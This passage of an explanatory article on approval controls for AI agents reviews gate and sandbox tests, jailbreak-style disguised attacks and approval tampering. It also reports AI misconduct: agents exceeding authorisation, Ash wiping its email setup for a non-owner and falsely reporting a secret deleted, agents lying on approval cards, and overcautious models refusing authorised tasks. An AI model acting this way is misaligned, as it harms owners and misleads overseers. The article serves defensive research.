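Jing added both protections after earlier versions failed tests. The first version tied the approval to a description of the action, not to the file. In an end-to-end trial, two of seven altered actions deleted a decoy file, but none of the seven ran after the fix. Across all 31 tests of tampering with an approved action or its approval, having the executor check the file increased the share of blocked attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%. Limiting each approval to a single use increased the share of blocked reuse attempts from 77.8% to 100%.

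The tests also uncovered two other problems, and reviewing the design had revealed none of the four. One was a programming error that stopped part of the system from working and made it reject some requests automatically, which looked like strictness. The other made the ledger lose 9.7% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.3% when eight did. An auditor reading the ledger could have missed nearly a third of what had happened, with no sign that entries were missing. Jing fixed this by making the processes take turns.

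### What the gate and the sandbox stopped

Jing wrote and finalized 313 test cases before testing any version of the system. The cases were 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attacks disguised to get past the rules, the 31 tampering tests, and 32 cases with a broken component, such as a missing policy file. In 28 of those 32, the system failed closed, meaning it blocked an action it could not check.

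The eight versions ranged from one that ran every command to the full system inside an operating-system sandbox. The sandbox limits which files the agent's commands can change, regardless of what the gate has approved. Jing's main measure, "effective attack success", is the share of 117 disguised attacks that a version permitted. It excludes five others that could never have run on the test computer.

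With no controls, 98.3% of these attacks got through. A simple rule-based gate stopped 64 attacks, cutting the rate to 43.6%. The rest of Jing's four-role system stopped another 15, bringing it to 30.8%, and adding the sandbox stopped 27 more, leaving nine attacks, or 7.7%. The sandbox restricts the damage an agent can do even with approval, so it works more like a spending limit than a separation of duties.

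The 7.7% is partly an estimate, because Jing predicted the sandbox's behaviour instead of running every case inside it. A later run of 94 attacks in the real sandbox produced 66 usable results, and five of those attacks (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is mostly luck, because the prediction for the same 66 attacks was 3.0%, and the five attacks that had an effect were all different from the five that Jing had expected to succeed among the 94. Of the five real successes, three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, one was contaminated by leftover files from the agent, and only one clearly escaped the sandbox.

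The evidence that the sandbox matters is stronger. Jing ran 88 attacks with the sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off changed 45 attacks from refused to executed, and none changed the other way. During an earlier attempt at this comparison, two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, so the results might differ on another operating system.

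The sandbox also blocked legitimate work, denying six of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 22%). Jing first counted 11 denials, but on review five of those tasks only read files, which the real sandbox would have allowed. The gate had approved all six of the remaining tasks, but its rules allowed the agent to work in places where the sandbox didn't let it make changes. Making the two sets of limits match should remove some of these denials.

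### When nobody answers "ask"

In all these headline figures, Jing counted "ask" as though the action had gone ahead. This assumes self-approval by the agent, meaning that the agent grants its own request. It is a reasonable worst case for an agent with no human present. If a hijacked agent can approve its own requests, "ask" gives no more protection than "allow".

In Jing's system, though, an "ask" that nobody answers becomes a rejection. The gate may therefore have held some of the nine attacks counted as getting through until the request expired. Jing defines a stricter count that excludes such attacks but doesn't use it for the headline comparisons.

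The same assumption may make the system look more convenient than it is. An ordinary task that the gate holds for approval counts as completed. But if the office manager asks for the old draft to be deleted overnight and the rules require approval, the request will expire while he's asleep and the file won't be deleted. The share of ordinary tasks that fail could therefore be higher than 11.1% for an agent that works alone.

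Jing's experiment had no human approver, whether a colleague or the requester. With one, the result would depend on how carefully that person checked. Jing warns that people can be persuaded to give an agent wider access. The Sydney nurses' required checks had little measurable effect on errors, which is another reason for caution.

### Telling a model to require approval

A simpler alternative to this setup is to write the rule into the model's instructions. Jing tested this with Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, giving all three the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 cases from the larger set, five times each. The models gave verdicts but didn't carry out any actions.

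Together they permitted 349 of 447 dangerous operations, or 78.1%, and 94.7% of the disguised attacks. But Jing again counted "ask" as permission, so the 78.1% includes any case where a model responded to a dangerous deletion by asking for approval, as the instruction required. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the models disobeyed, and the article's main text doesn't separate requests for approval from outright permission for dangerous operations.

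For GPT-6 Astra, the published figures do show a minimum for how often it disobeyed. It never refused anything, and it asked for approval in 32.7% of its calls, or about 245 out of 750. Of those 750 calls, 445 were openly dangerous or disguised cases. Even if every request for approval had fallen among those 445, Astra would have let about 200 of them (45%) through without asking. According to Jing, it treated a plain request to carry out an action as permission to do it. An agent that reasons this way would take the office manager's instruction to pay the printer as approval, so the rule would have no effect.

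The other two models were more cautious, sometimes when they didn't need to be. On ordinary tasks, Claude asked for confirmation in 28.0% of calls and DeepSeek in 62.7%. A user who is asked to confirm most harmless tasks may soon start agreeing by reflex, as NIST's August post warned.

The models' 78.1% is for openly dangerous operations, so it is better compared with the 23.0% "false allow" rate that Jing reports for the full system, which fits 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. The full system's 7.7% is for disguised attacks, on which the models' rates range from 89.8% to 100%, taking each model's majority answer. The models saw only a sample of the cases that the system faced, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

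*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Seven models were given simulated tasks in personnel management and server maintenance and told to pause if information or authorisation was missing. They stopped 63% to 83% of the 120 hazardous actions. Scoring probably explains much of the difference from Jing's result, since this study counted a pause as a success. Its hazards were also mostly gaps in a request, such as a bonus with no amount, rather than attacks designed to get past a rule.

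Their results for legitimate work were much worse for some models. Without the instruction, GPT-4o completed 19 of 24 tasks that the user had explicitly authorised, but with it, only one. Both Claude models also refused nearly all of these tasks with the instruction, while GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models completed more than they had without it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a loop in which a model keeps asking for confirmation even after it has received approval.

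They then moved the check outside the model, as Jing did. Software intercepted each action, and a separate language model read the conversation to decide whether the user had authorised it. This stopped 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous actions and let through 75% to 92% of the authorised ones. The check accepted the user's own confirmation, so it did not require approval from a second person.

### The same question, a different answer

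Jing's models also sometimes gave different answers to the same case. The least consistent model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% of cases, and the most consistent did so in 71.3%. Jing had set the models' temperature to zero, which is meant to make their answers as repeatable as possible.

The models were less erratic on any single run than these figures suggest. If a model gave its usual answer 87% of the time, independently on each run, all five answers would match about half the time. But that is still poor for an approval rule, because an agent can ask again. If the usual answer was a refusal, five attempts would give the agent roughly a 50% chance of getting at least one different answer. Jing's gate always gives the same verdict for the same action and rules.

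The actions vary too. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models the same 19 tasks repeatedly. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools and 0.69 for filling in the same details. An agent asked twice to pay the printer may therefore use the payment tool both times but enter a different reference or amount. Approval to use the payment tool would cover either version, while approval of an exact payment would cover only that payment.

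Agents can also exceed their instructions without an attacker or a dangerous command. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks where nothing technical prevented the agent from doing more than the user had authorised. When asked to diagnose a programming error with help from an online forum, one agent posted a reply there from the user's account without permission. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate barely changed when the models were set to reason for longer, from 19.3% at low effort to 19.1% at high.

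The agents could consult a simulated user, who refused any proposal that went beyond the original authorisation. They consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. In 14.0% of those runs, they still did something the user hadn't authorised, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may have helped, but the agents chose when to ask, so the tasks that prompted a question may have differed in other ways.

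### Similar rules in OpenPort and L3M

Two other designs from 2026 put approval outside the agent's reach. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and a company's software. By default, an agent's request to change something becomes a draft, which an operator approves or rejects through a separate set of controls. The agent's credentials alone must not be enough to approve a high-risk change. Administrators can let the agent make some changes directly, but only for a limited period.

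OpenPort can also detect when relevant records change after the agent prepares a request, which binding alone doesn't do. Suppose somebody changes the printer's bank details in the supplier list while a draft payment waits overnight. The draft is the same, but the money would go to a different account. An optional feature takes a digest of the relevant records when the agent prepares the request and checks them again before the action goes ahead. If they no longer match, the approval doesn't count and the operator has to review the request again.

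Zhu and colleagues call their approval rule separation of duties, but it separates credentials rather than people. The operator who approves a draft may also have told the agent to create it. OpenPort's audit record includes both the approving operator and the user whose identity the agent used, so a firm could reject approvals where the two match. This check would fail if the agent acted under its own account, as would Sandhu's voucher check.

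L3M, a system developed at Amazon for running agents (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026), follows the principle that no party able to produce an effect may also authorise it. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of instructions for building software, but only a person can approve the file for use. The approval is a digest of the file's contents, so any later edit cancels the approval. For other actions that the system can't undo or confine in advance, a second model reviews the proposal, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree. When nobody is present, the default is to reject.

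Eisenach and colleagues give mathematical proofs for some of L3M's checks, including a proof that an agent can't grant itself more authority. They don't claim that the person will decide well. L3M treats the agent as the author of the Makefile, so a developer who told the agent what to write can still approve the result, as in Jing's system.

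## Should the agent itself refuse the requester's approval?

In February 2026, an AI agent called Ash twice asked for confirmation before wiping its email setup. The researcher who had requested the wipe confirmed it both times, although she owned neither the agent nor its email account. An agent that refused to count a requester's approval would have stopped and looked for another approver. The systems that Jing, Zhu and Eisenach built let the firm decide whether requesters may approve their own requests, and many firms will never have considered the question.

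### Ash and the email account

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week red-team study in which twenty AI researchers deliberately tried to make a group of agents fail. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions. The researchers called everyone else who wrote to it a "non-owner". The agents could use any tool on their machines and edit the files that held their own instructions.

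Natalie, a non-owner, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, within limits, but then revealed that the secret existed. Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for that, but after she pressed it, it found that it could reset the whole email account on its machine. She asked for the reset. Ash kept looking for alternatives, then offered the reset again as a "nuclear" option. She approved it, and approved it again when Ash checked once more.

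The reset wiped the email setup from Ash's machine, so the agent could no longer reach its mail. Chris, its owner, wrote "You broke my toy" and had to reinstall the setup by hand. The reset did not remove the secret. Ash reported that it was gone, but Chris could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Ash's questions established that Natalie meant what she said, which nobody doubted. Asking her a third time would have produced the same answer. Ash needed to ask Chris whether the email setup was Natalie's to destroy.

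The episode is more direct evidence for checking an approver's authority than for barring requesters from approving their own requests. If a second non-owner had confirmed the reset, the requester and the approver would have been different people, and Chris would still have lost the email setup. If Chris had asked for the reset, Chris's own confirmation would have been enough.

Other agents in the study also acted for people who had no authority over them. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 email records and later the text of nine emails unrelated to that person. Another agent, Doug, refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address. Jarvis, another agent, refused to give a non-owner its owner's Social Security number, then disclosed it by sharing a complete email that contained it. The agents mostly refused requests that looked harmful and carried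 out the rest, whoever was asking.

The researchers were looking for failures, so the study can't show how often agents behave like this. They also report attempts that failed, including some in which agents rejected manipulation. But they judged that the agents could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners. The agents asked people for instructions more readily than the researchers had expected, but Ash asked the wrong person.

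### What developers tell their models

The companies that train the models can try to teach them whom to ask for approval. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from operators, who build products with it, and from users, who talk to it. It should respect a user's right to make decisions "about things within their own life and purview". An office manager's holiday photographs fall within his purview, but the firm's bank account does so only as far as the firm allows.

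Operators can restrict what users may change. Claude should generally follow such a restriction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even if the operator doesn't state one. A firm could tell Claude that refunds above $500 need the finance director's approval. If the office manager then asks for a $900 refund and says he approves it, Claude should normally follow the firm's instruction rather than his.

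Anthropic also asks Claude to be more cautious about messages that loosen a limit than about messages that tighten one. Suppose the office manager pastes in a note, apparently from the operator, that lifts the $500 limit. Unless Claude can verify the note, Claude should trust the note no more than the manager's own words. A note to hold every refund needs less scrutiny, because Claude would hold them if the manager himself asked.

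A similar principle covers messages from other agents. When Claude gives part of a task to other copies of itself, it should treat what they send back as information, not instructions. If one of them reports that the finance director has approved the refund, Claude has evidence of an approval but not the approval itself. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the constitution "doesn't really consider" communication between agents. This objection seems too strong given the passage on copies of Claude, though that passage doesn't discuss approvals specifically.

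Under these passages, the weight of an approval depends on whose affairs the action concerns and what the operator has allowed. They don't disqualify an approval just because the requester gave it. But consent isn't always enough. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm among the things Claude should not do, even if a user asks for them.

Anthropic defines users by their role in the conversation, so a user need not be the agent's owner. In the red-team study, a non-owner's Discord message may have looked to the model much like one from the owner. Doug and Mira, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, did most of what a non-owner asked. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, so the email reset doesn't test Anthropic's approach. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

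OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its "chain of command", which determines what the model should do when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Under the version of October 27, 2025, the model should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer kind of answer (OpenAI, 2025). An office manager's "yes, go ahead" is a user's instruction, so this general rule gives the model no reason to discount it. If the developer has told the model to wait for a colleague, the chain of command determines which instruction the model should follow.

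OpenAI also wants models to stay within bounds and control side effects, especially when an instruction leaves details open. This should help when an agent adds something nobody requested. It would have helped less with Ash, because Natalie had explicitly approved the reset.

### The case for refusing

A requester who has his facts wrong will probably repeat the mistake when he approves, though he can still catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 payments are wrong, 150 because the agent misread something and 50 because the requester was mistaken. If requesters notice 80% of the agent's errors and none of their own, 80 bad payments remain after they confirm. If a colleague checks instead and notices 80% of all errors, 40 remain. Using both checks leaves 16 if the colleague looks just as carefully after the requester has checked, but the hospital studies give reason to doubt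 that he would. An agent that refuses to count the requester's approval should therefore still ask for his confirmation.

The requester may also lack the authority to approve, as Natalie did. The agent is well placed to stop such a request because it sees it before any harm occurs, but it often can't tell who has authority. It may see only a name on a chat service, and Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. Their study also found that agents were vulnerable to people posing as the agents' owners. An approval service that requires a login can check identity more reliably than a model reading messages.

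Another argument for refusal is that nothing else may enforce the rule. *Authorization boundaries*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, states that "approval exists only where you build it." One of its examples is a program that sends students' grades directly to Canvas, a system for running courses. The permission prompts in the agent's software don't cover that connection, and the computer's operating system can't tell a right grade from a wrong one. If a lecturer tells an agent to raise a grade and the university hasn't built an approval step, the agent's refusal may be the only safeguard. Similarly, Amazon's Kiro reportedly worked without the second approval that engineers normally needed.

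Refusal is still a weak substitute for the missing approval step. An outsider who has hijacked the agent can make it stop refusing, and a lecturer with access to Canvas can change the grade by hand. Ash and the other agents could rewrite their own instructions, so they could have removed a rule stored there. The slides instead recommend having the agent prepare an exact proposal, which a person must release and the software must recheck before it takes effect. An agent's refusal is useful as a backup to that arrangement, or until someone builds it. It could do harm if a firm concludes that refusal makes the approval step unnecessary.

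### The case against refusing

An agent seldom knows the organisation's rules. The firm may let an office manager approve printing costs up to $10,000 alone, without anyone having told the agent. If the agent then refuses his approval of the $8,400 brochures, it imposes a rule the firm chose not to have.

The firm can solve much of this by putting its approval limits in the agent's instructions. If it hasn't, the agent can look for a written policy or ask. If the agent still doesn't know, the sensible choice depends on the amount. Suppose the agent estimates a 5% chance that the firm requires a second person, a needless delay costs $20, one payment in 100 is bad, and a second person would catch every bad payment. Going ahead with the $8,400 brochure payment then costs the firm an average of $4.20 (5% of 1% of $8,400), while holding it costs an average of $19 (95% of $20). For a $440,000 wire,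 going ahead costs an average of $220, and holding it still costs $19.

These figures are invented, and an agent's 5% estimate could be badly wrong. The figures also ignore that people who are prompted often tend to approve by reflex. But they show why the same doubt can justify holding a large transfer and not a small one.

Another objection is that an agent's judgement varies. Jing found that models often gave different verdicts on the same case, and Jarvis protected a Social Security number in one exchange but later disclosed it. An employee who is refused can ask again in different words, so staff may learn which wording works rather than what the rule is.

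People are inconsistent approvers too, but a firm doesn't have to rely on a person's or an agent's judgement for actions it can list in advance. Fixed software can hold every change to a supplier's bank details, however the requester phrases it. The agent's judgement then matters for cases that nobody listed. In those cases, wrongly holding an action may do much less harm than wrongly going ahead. If Ash had held the reset, Natalie would have had to wait for Chris, but going ahead destroyed the email setup.

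A harder objection to answer is that people don't need anyone's permission to delete their own files, so an agent that demands a second person's approval is being paternalistic. Anthropic's list of ways Claude can be overcautious includes checking in more than necessary on simple tasks and assuming bad intent without reason. An agent shouldn't refuse an owner's approval for something that affects only the owner.

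But owning an agent doesn't mean owning everything it can reach. In the red-team study, "owner" meant the person who set up the agent and controlled it. An office manager could own his firm's agent in that sense without owning any of the money it can spend. Choice Escrow controlled its trust account, but the money in it belonged to property buyers. Even the reset of Ash's email affected the people corresponding with the agent.

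Refusals may also drive people towards less careful tools, though the evidence is indirect. Jim Payne of Choice Escrow expected his colleagues to share passwords if every wire needed two people, and a Bitbucket user switched off the approval check to merge a change. Neither case involved an agent, but both suggest that people will avoid a check that gets in the way of their work.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that an agent that stops at every question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops may misread what the user wanted. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. That should make Claude ask more often, but asking the requester helps only if the requester is the right person to answer.

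An agent that refuses the office manager's approval can reduce the temptation to switch tools by preparing the payment and sending it to the right colleague, so the manager has little left to do except wait. The firm can also make switching pointless by having the bank require a second user to release a payment, since a less careful agent would have to wait for that user too.

### A candidate rule

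An agent should refuse to count the requester's approval when the action uses another party's assets or authority and that party requires a second person's approval. This rule is an original proposal and does not appear in the red-team study or the developers' documents. A broader rule against ever accepting the requester's approval would stop people from managing their own affairs.

The other party might be an employer, a client or a relative. Its assets include money, data and accounts. Using its authority means acting in its name, for example by signing a contract for a firm.

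The rule has a gap in Ash's case. The email setup was Chris's, but Chris had presumably never thought to require a second person for a reset. The second half of the rule would then not apply, and the rule would not disqualify Natalie's approval. The agent therefore has to check first whether the requester is allowed to make decisions about the asset. Natalie wasn't, so Ash should have declined the reset or referred it to Chris. The candidate rule is for people who could otherwise approve the action, such as an office manager with authority over payments.

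**Deleting one's own photographs.** Suppose a woman asks an agent to delete 1,200 of her holiday photographs from her online storage. Nobody else has a say in what happens to them, so the agent should accept her approval and proceed. If she can't recover them afterwards, the agent should first show her the folder and the number of files, in case it has chosen the wrong folder. Once she confirms the folder is right, the agent doesn't need to ask again.

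If the folder is a shared album, some of the photos may belong to her brother. He has probably never made a rule about second approvals, but that doesn't give her the right to delete his photos. The agent can delete hers and leave his until he agrees. If it can't tell whose they are, it should ask her before it deletes anything.

An office manager receives an email saying that the firm's printing company has changed banks, and he tells the agent to update the company's bank details in the supplier list. The firm requires a second person to approve such changes, so the agent should draft the new entry, leave the old one in place, and send the draft to the colleague the firm has named as approver.

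The agent should still ask the office manager to confirm the account number, since he can catch a copying error. But he can't rule out that a thief wrote the email. The approver should therefore see the original email alongside the old and new details, and ring the printer on a number the firm already had.

The approver has to give her approval directly. If the office manager writes "she's fine with it", that isn't enough, because it is only his report of her approval. If the account number changes after she has agreed, the agent needs a new approval. It should also ask her what to do about any payment due in the meantime, because the old account may be closed and the new one may belong to a thief.

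If the firm has named no approver, or has named the office manager himself, the agent should keep holding the change and tell him why. It shouldn't choose a colleague on its own, since it could easily pick whoever answers fastest. If the firm doesn't require a second person, the office manager's approval counts and the agent can proceed, though it would be wise to suggest the phone call. If the agent can't find out what the firm requires, it should hold the change, because one false entry could misdirect every later payment meant for the printer.

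**Granting oneself access.** The office manager asks the agent to give him access to the payroll records. The agent is technically able to do this, but the firm requires the head of payroll to approve new access. His own approval doesn't count, and here the agent should decline the change rather than hold a draft of it.

Changes to access rights should be treated differently from changes to bank details because they can change what the agent itself may do. If the agent works with the office manager's permissions, giving him access to the payroll records also gives the agent access. New permissions can also let somebody approve later actions. An agent should not make a change that expands its own permissions, even if the change has been approved.

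An agent that declines can still help the office manager by submitting an access request through the firm's usual process. The head of payroll then decides, as the designated approver does in Vuppala's design.

Someone who wants to regain access to a folder on her own computer is using nobody else's authority, so the agent can proceed once she has confirmed the request. A firm's systems administrator is a harder case because her job includes granting access to other people, and the software will probably let her grant it to herself. If the firm requires a second person to approve that, the agent should decline, even if the software allows it. If it doesn't, and the firm has given her general authority over access, the candidate rule lets her approve her own access. The agent could suggest telling the head of payroll, but the rule gives it no basis for insisting.

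## What a person working alone can do

Four-eyes approval requires a second person to review an agent's action, and Ruth, who runs an online shop alone, doesn't have one. She can still stop her agent from approving its own actions and limit the damage a mistake can do. It is much harder to replace a colleague who would notice Ruth's own mistakes.

### Two steps and one person

Computer scientists study this problem using workflows, which are tasks divided into steps. *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) defines a plan as an assignment of one user to each step. A plan is valid if every user is authorized to perform their step and the plan breaks no other rule. A workflow is satisfiable if it has at least one valid plan.

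Suppose paying the shop's supplier takes a request and an approval, which must come from different people. With Ruth and Owen, either could make the request and the other approve it. With Ruth alone, she would have to do both, which breaks the rule, so the supplier never gets paid. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) compares a workflow that nobody can complete to a denial of service, the security term for making a system unusable.

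A person working alone doesn't achieve separation of duties by giving an agent its own account. In *The bi-objective workflow satisfiability problem and workflow resiliency*, Crampton, Gutin and colleagues (2015) express separation of duty as a requirement that at least two users carry out the two steps. They expect a person, or software under a person's control, to trigger each step. On that view, a step that a person's agent performs is still that person's, so only one user has carried out both steps.

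Wang and Li also consider absences, and call a workflow resilient to a given number of them if the remaining users can complete it, whoever is missing. If n people can each do either step of the supplier payment, it can be completed with up to n − 2 of them absent. Two people are therefore enough only if neither is away. Ruth works alone, so she is one person short even when nobody is absent. Wang and Li also define stricter versions of resilience for absences that begin partway through a workflow, which would matter if a payment waited overnight for approval.

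A probability is often more useful than a yes or no. Suppose that k people other than the requester could approve, and that each is free with probability a, independently of the others. They are all busy with probability (1 − a)^k, so the chance that somebody is free is

1 − (1 − a)^k

If each person is free half the time (a = 0.5), the chance that at least one approver is free is 87.5% with three possible approvers, 50% with one, and zero with none. The real figure for a team is probably lower, because colleagues who keep the same office hours are away at the same times.

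Waiting longer can make up for having few approvers. If one approver checks a request three times, with a 50% chance of being free each time, the chance of an answer is 87.5%, the same as with three such approvers who each check once. Ruth works alone and has no other approver, so her chance stays at zero however long she waits.

When no valid plan exists, Crampton and colleagues suggest choosing the "least bad" one. They assign a penalty to each broken rule and keep penalties for breaking authority rules apart from those for breaking separation rules, because the firm chooses who has authority for a step, while the law may require that two people take part. Ruth could break the separation rule by approving her own payment, or break the authority rule by asking somebody without authority to approve it. In their example of a six-step purchase order, with made-up absence rates, the chance of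 completing every step is at least 86% if the firm keeps every separation rule and at least 90% if it may break one. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes the general task as reconciling compliance with business continuity.

Ruth loses less by breaking the rule than a larger firm would. She can't embezzle her own money, so she loses little protection against dishonest requesters. She does lose protection against her own false beliefs, such as thinking that a delivery came when it didn't. When a sole administrator who looks after an employer's servers breaks the rule, the employer loses protection against both dishonesty and false beliefs.

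### One person, two channels

Ruth can follow the rule of channel separation. AlpacaX uses it in Alpacon, a product that controls what people and agents may do on a company's servers. Kwak (2026) explains in *Out-of-band approval* that one person may request an action from a command line and approve it from Slack, a workplace chat service. Kwak, who leads sales and partnerships at AlpacaX, says this "keeps a single-admin workspace functional".

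Alpacon never accepts an approval made through a command line or with the kind of credential that programs use. When somebody approves an action, Alpacon identifies the channel from the credential and checks it against the workspace's list. A new channel can't be used for approvals until somebody registers it. Alpacon doesn't try to tell from behaviour whether a person or an agent is acting, because an agent could imitate a person.

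This rule protects Ruth from an agent that approves its own request, and from a thief who has stolen only the agent's credential. It doesn't protect her from her own mistakes. It also doesn't stop a dishonest administrator, and Kwak says AlpacaX did not design it to. Kwak also concedes that the rule fails if a person gives the agent a logged-in browser, and that it doesn't cover changes to who may approve. The rule separates types of credential, not devices, so a virus on Ruth's computer might reach both credentials.

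By default, Alpacon only records the commands its risk check flags, so a workspace also has to turn on enforcement for them. AlpacaX plans to offer person separation but doesn't yet. Kwak reports no tests of the channel rule.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a specification for collections of documents that agents consult, lets people who work alone skip the approval step. Each collection has one of two modes. In governed mode, a new document starts as a draft, and agents can't use it until a reviewer other than its author publishes it, so a person working alone could never publish their own documents. In ungoverned mode, which is the default, agents can use a new document immediately. Sulpovar and colleagues consider this suitable when the same person writes and uses the documents.

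Suppose Ruth types "300 days" instead of "30 days" in the shop's refund policy. In ungoverned mode, her customer-service agent can start applying the wrong policy at once. A hijacked agent with permission to write documents could add a false policy just as quickly.

Both modes keep a history in which each entry contains a code calculated from the earlier entries, so altering an old version leaves evidence. They also record which version of a document an agent read, so Ruth could find out which refunds relied on the 300-day policy, but only after they had gone out. Governed mode would give a colleague a chance to notice the extra zero before then. Neither mode can stop an authorised writer from tampering with documents or a reviewer from approving false information, and ContextNest relies on other software to prevent impersonation. A single setting switches between the modes, so the agent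 shouldn't be able to change it.

### When an approval is independent

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) combines channel separation and binding in its criterion for an independent approval. Taking over the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. Ruth can meet this criterion alone because it doesn't require a second person.

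The idea of independent approval comes from login and payment security. If someone types a password and a one-time code into the same fake web page, the thief gets both, so the code adds no protection. European payment rules also tie each approval code to the amount and the payee, so it can't be used for any other payment. For an AI agent, independence depends on whether the agent can access the means of approval. Kodathala and colleagues would not count a passkey on the agent's own computer as independent.

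They built Agent Step-Up (ASU), which meets the criterion. A gateway on a separate computer receives the agent's proposed action and writes the approval card itself. The card lists every recipient and account, and it puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Ruth would approve the action with a passkey on her phone. The gateway would then carry out the stored action once and refuse any changed details, much as Jing's system does.

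Kodathala and colleagues proved several of ASU's properties with an automated checker. The proofs assume that the person bases the decision on the trusted part of the card, that only the phone's owner can register the first passkey, and that the approval page shows the action it sends to the phone for signing.

In the opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky also proposes that each approval expire after a short time, such as five minutes, so that one face scan doesn't cover a later payment.

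Many tools that Ruth might use don't meet the criterion by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software packages that developers use to build and run agents, by testing nine and reviewing the code of the tenth. One runtime had no approval feature, and two had more than one. The researchers could measure binding, meaning whether the approved action stays fixed, for eight features. Three kept the action fixed, one did so only partly, and four allowed it to change after approval.

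The researchers also tested seven features for a limit on how many approval requests an agent could raise in one run, and none had one. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 requests. From reading the documentation and code, the researchers concluded that none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. A careful developer can add some of these protections. The audit left out three proprietary coding tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

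### What the trusted card changes

The researchers first tested ASU with simulated approvers. Attacks that altered or reused an approval after the approver had given it always succeeded without binding and never succeeded against ASU.

Binding can't help if the agent misleads Ruth before she approves. Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents, and had the agent lie about what it was doing. When the agent wrote the card, 54% of the attacks succeeded. When the gateway wrote it and the simulated approver compared the whole card with the task, 3% did. When the approver simply believed the agent's explanation, 54% succeeded even with the gateway's card, but removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. Ruth would therefore do well to keep the box with the agent's explanation closed.

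Fifteen language models from nine companies then acted as approvers. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. The models caught 30% of the attacks when working from the agent's description and 98% with the trusted card. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out an extra recipient. All 15 models approved the email based on that description but refused it when they saw the card.

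The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw only the description. But the test used placeholder text instead of real messages, and the models objected to the placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%.

The experiments involved no human approvers, so the 98% doesn't predict how often Ruth would catch an attack. It suggests that the card contains what an attentive reader needs to catch one, but a tired reader may still miss it. When a hijacked agent sent one request after another, a simulated approver with assumed human error rates eventually let an attack through 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on the number of requests.

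Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether Ruth would need the phone. They compared it with a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons and throughout the AgentDojo tests. The three differences came from an option to allow similar actions in future, which only the phone version offered, so the second device itself added nothing measurable.

But no attack in these experiments took control of the computer's display. A virus like the one at Choice Escrow might defeat a confirmation on the same machine. Confirming on the computer may be enough for Ruth's routine changes, but it makes more sense to confirm large payments on a phone.

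### How people did with better information

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people on requests that look harmless unless the approver knows what happened earlier. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send that auditor a report, which seems fine, but the agent has copied the full invoice records into it.

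Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% for people who also saw the exact details, and to 32.5% for those who had the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps as well. A fourth group had the same facts as the third, arranged to show how the earlier steps affected the pending action, and approved 24.2%.

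The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Extra information helped more clearly, but it also made people slightly less willing to approve safe requests. They approved 91.7% of safe requests with the short description and 85.8% with the fullest card.

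The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 with the fullest card. If Ruth approved 50 actions a day, the fullest card would add about 14 minutes. She might do better than the volunteers because she would remember her own instructions, or worse because nearly all her agent's requests would be safe and she could get used to approving them. People shown all the relevant facts still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so Ruth needs some protection that doesn't depend on her reading the card well.

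### Waiting before the action runs

A delay lets Ruth check her own work later. The bank could hold her agent's payment for a day and send a notice to her phone, giving her time to cancel it. If she reads her notices once every 24 hours, a 12-hour delay gives her a 50% chance of seeing the payment before the money leaves. With a 24-hour delay she is certain to see it in time, but she may not read it carefully.

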